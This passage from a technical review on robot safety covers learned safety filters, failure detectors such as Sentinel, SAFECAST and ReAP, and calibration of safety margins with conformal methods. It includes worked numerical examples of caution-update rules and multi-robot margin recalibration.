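The full filter reduced failures in every comparison and increased the number of completed tasks, so it did more than stop the robot. The robot still failed in at least a fifth of these trials. Another version, which did not separate missing knowledge from noise, failed slightly less often on the standard task (18 per cent of trials). But it replaced 51 per cent of actions, ran out of time in 28 per cent of trials and succeeded in 54 per cent, fewer than with no filter.

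Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm playing Jenga to replay 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The blocks were arranged as in training. The tower fell in 8 per cent of replays with the full filter and in 82 per cent with the filter for known failures. In unfamiliar scenes, the system halts if even the fallback action is too uncertain. In demonstrations, it kept working when the target block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different. A robot moved to an unfamiliar workspace could therefore halt as soon as it starts.

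The opposite error is also possible. Cao and Bansal (2026) point out in *When World Models Lie* that the networks' disagreement can stay small while the world model's predictions differ from what the robot observes. They measure that difference directly and use adaptive conformal inference to update the range of latent states that the filter checks. The filter then acts on the lowest safety value in that range. This updating suits robots because they observe the true outcome of each prediction one step later, without anyone labelling it. Cao and Bansal report significantly fewer failures than with earlier filters, in simulation and on hardware, while the robots still completed their tasks. Their coverage guarantee applies to the range of latent states and does not bound the failure rate.

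### Failure detectors for learned policies

A failure detector is simpler than a safety filter because it only monitors the robot and raises an alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one called Sentinel, which combines two checks. One measures whether the policy's successive plans for the next few actions are consistent with each other. The other uses a vision-language model to assess from video of the robot whether the task is progressing.

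Sentinel needs only successful runs and a description of the task, so a developer can build it without causing failures. But calibrating on successful runs can limit only false alarms. To estimate how many failures a detector misses, the developer needs examples of failures.

According to *SAFECAST* (2026), recent detectors use conformal prediction to set thresholds that vary over the episode. This helps because a normal score may rise at predictable moments, such as when the gripper touches an object. A constant threshold must allow for the highest normal peak, so it can miss a smaller but abnormal rise at another time. A simple alternative is to subtract the typical score at each moment, estimated from separate runs, then calibrate the threshold on the largest remaining excess in each episode. However, the timing may not carry over to a new workspace. If the object is further away, the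 normal peak comes later than expected and can trigger a false alarm.

*SAFECAST* addresses such changes by using deliberate perturbations to train and calibrate a detector for vision-language-action policies, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. A new workspace may still differ in ways the perturbations do not cover.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one network on successful and failed runs to recognise failures in images. A second network predicts how a proposed action would change the first network's representation of the scene, so the system can warn of a failure before the robot acts. Liu, Qing and colleagues tested it with several robot policies, in simulation and in the real world, and report a good balance between accurate and early warnings. Testing with different policies does not by itself show that a detector's threshold will work in a workspace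 unlike the one used for calibration.

### How recalibration can go in circles

Episode-level calibration does not help if the threshold itself changes the episodes. Suppose a delivery robot keeps a safety margin around the predicted positions of people. With a margin of 1 metre, it has to avoid crowds, and its worst prediction error is below 0.3 metres in 90 per cent of episodes. The developer therefore reduces the margin to 0.3 metres. The robot now drives through crowds, where people are harder to predict, and the 90 per cent quantile of the worst error rises to 1 metre. Recalibrating restores the original margin, and the cycle starts again. Each calibration is correct only for the behaviour that produced its data, which the new margin then changes.

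More data would not stop this cycle. The developer needs either a rule that works on any sequence of outcomes or a limit on how much changing the margin can affect the errors.

### Adjusting caution from observed loss

Lekeufack and colleagues proposed a rule of the first kind in *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023). Instead of calibrating prediction sets, it adjusts the robot's decisions directly. The robot has a caution parameter c, such as its distance from people, and each decision produces a loss lₜ between 0 and 1. After observing the loss, the robot updates its caution:

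cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + η(lₜ − α).

This is the same update as for the score threshold in the previous section, but with a loss in place of a missed label. The loss counts only mistakes that matter for the decision, so a poor prediction about a distant pedestrian does not make the robot more cautious if it has no effect on safety.

The guarantee needs a level of caution that is "eventually safe". *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) states the condition: if c stays at or above some level c_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps must be at most α, whatever happens. If c starts no higher than c_safe + η, then after any T ≥ K steps

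average loss ≤ α + (c_safe − c₁ + Kη) / (ηT).

Summing the updates, as in adaptive conformal inference, shows that the total loss exceeds αT by the rise in c divided by η. Caution can rise past c_safe by at most about Kη, because K steps above that level produce enough low losses to stop the rise. The result holds for every sequence of outcomes, including those the robot's own behaviour causes.

Suppose the loss is 1 when the robot comes too close to a person and 0 otherwise, with α = 0.05, η = 0.05, c₁ = 0, c_safe = 1 and K = 20. The robot can then have up to 40 close approaches beyond the permitted 5 per cent of steps. Close approaches can therefore make up at most 25 per cent of the first 200 steps and 9 per cent of the first 1,000.

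Lekeufack and colleagues applied the method in three simulations: robot navigation using the Stanford Drone Dataset, stock trading and robot manufacturing. In a real workspace, the developer would first have to find a setting that is eventually safe. Standing still may qualify for a slow robot on the ground, but not for a car on a motorway. If standing still is the only such setting, the robot can meet its target mostly by standing still. With α = 0.05, one loss raises caution by as much as 19 steps without a loss lower it, so a robot that comes too close every time it moves would stand still for about 19 steps in 20. To keep working, it needs a safe setting that still allows progress, such as driving slowly.

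### Recalibrating with a limit on the change

Cherenson and Panagou take the other approach for teams of robots. They assume a known limit κ on how much the errors can grow when a safety margin changes. For a team with a single margin, an update works as follows:

1. Run a batch of missions with the current margin r.
2. Score each mission by its worst robot, or by a less extreme one if the user allows some robots to exceed the margin.
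3. Compute a high quantile q of the mission scores, chosen so that the guarantee holds for most calibration samples.
4. Choose a new margin r′ that satisfies r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.
5. If no margin satisfies this, return to a conservative starting margin.

The last term is a worst-case allowance for shift, but it covers only the shift that the update causes. Scoring whole missions also accounts for dependence between robots, since 300 ten-robot missions count as 300 cases, not 3,000.

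κ limits how far the margin can move in one update. If q is below r, the update can close at most 1/(1 + κ) of the gap between them. With r = 2 and q = 1, the margin can fall to 1.23 if κ = 0.3, but only to 1.91 if κ = 10. If q is above r, the margin has to rise, and a solution exists only if κ is below 1. If there is no solution, the team goes back to the starting margin.

Cherenson and Panagou tested the method in three simulations. In one, six drones of two types carried a load together. Each type had a margin for errors in the force its drones applied, and both margins started at 1.5 newtons. After five batches of 500 missions, the margin for light-lift drones had fallen to 0.16 newtons, while the margin for heavy-lift drones was still 1.48. Coverage was 99.9 and 96.1 per cent against a target of 90, so both margins were more cautious than the target required.

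In another simulation, teams of ground robots and drones moved in formation around obstacles. The method reduced the margins over ten updates and kept coverage above 90 per cent. In a version that ignored the effect of its own updates, coverage fell below the target and more robots collided. The value of κ was 9.4 for ground robots and 10.3 for drones. At κ = 10, if q stayed the same, at least 39 per cent of the gap would remain after ten updates of 300 missions each.

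The missions were all drawn at random from the same simulated distribution, so these experiments did not test a new site. At a new site, the developer would need a value of κ that still holds and a starting margin that is already safe. Cherenson and Panagou assume such a margin exists, and their method cannot establish it without running missions.

The starting margin must also be small enough to let the robots move. In the formation task, ground robots could accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² in each direction, and their starting margin for acceleration errors was 1.35 m/s². Near an obstacle, the controller has to hold that much acceleration in reserve. If the margin were well above the robots' limit, the controller might have no command it could show to be safe.
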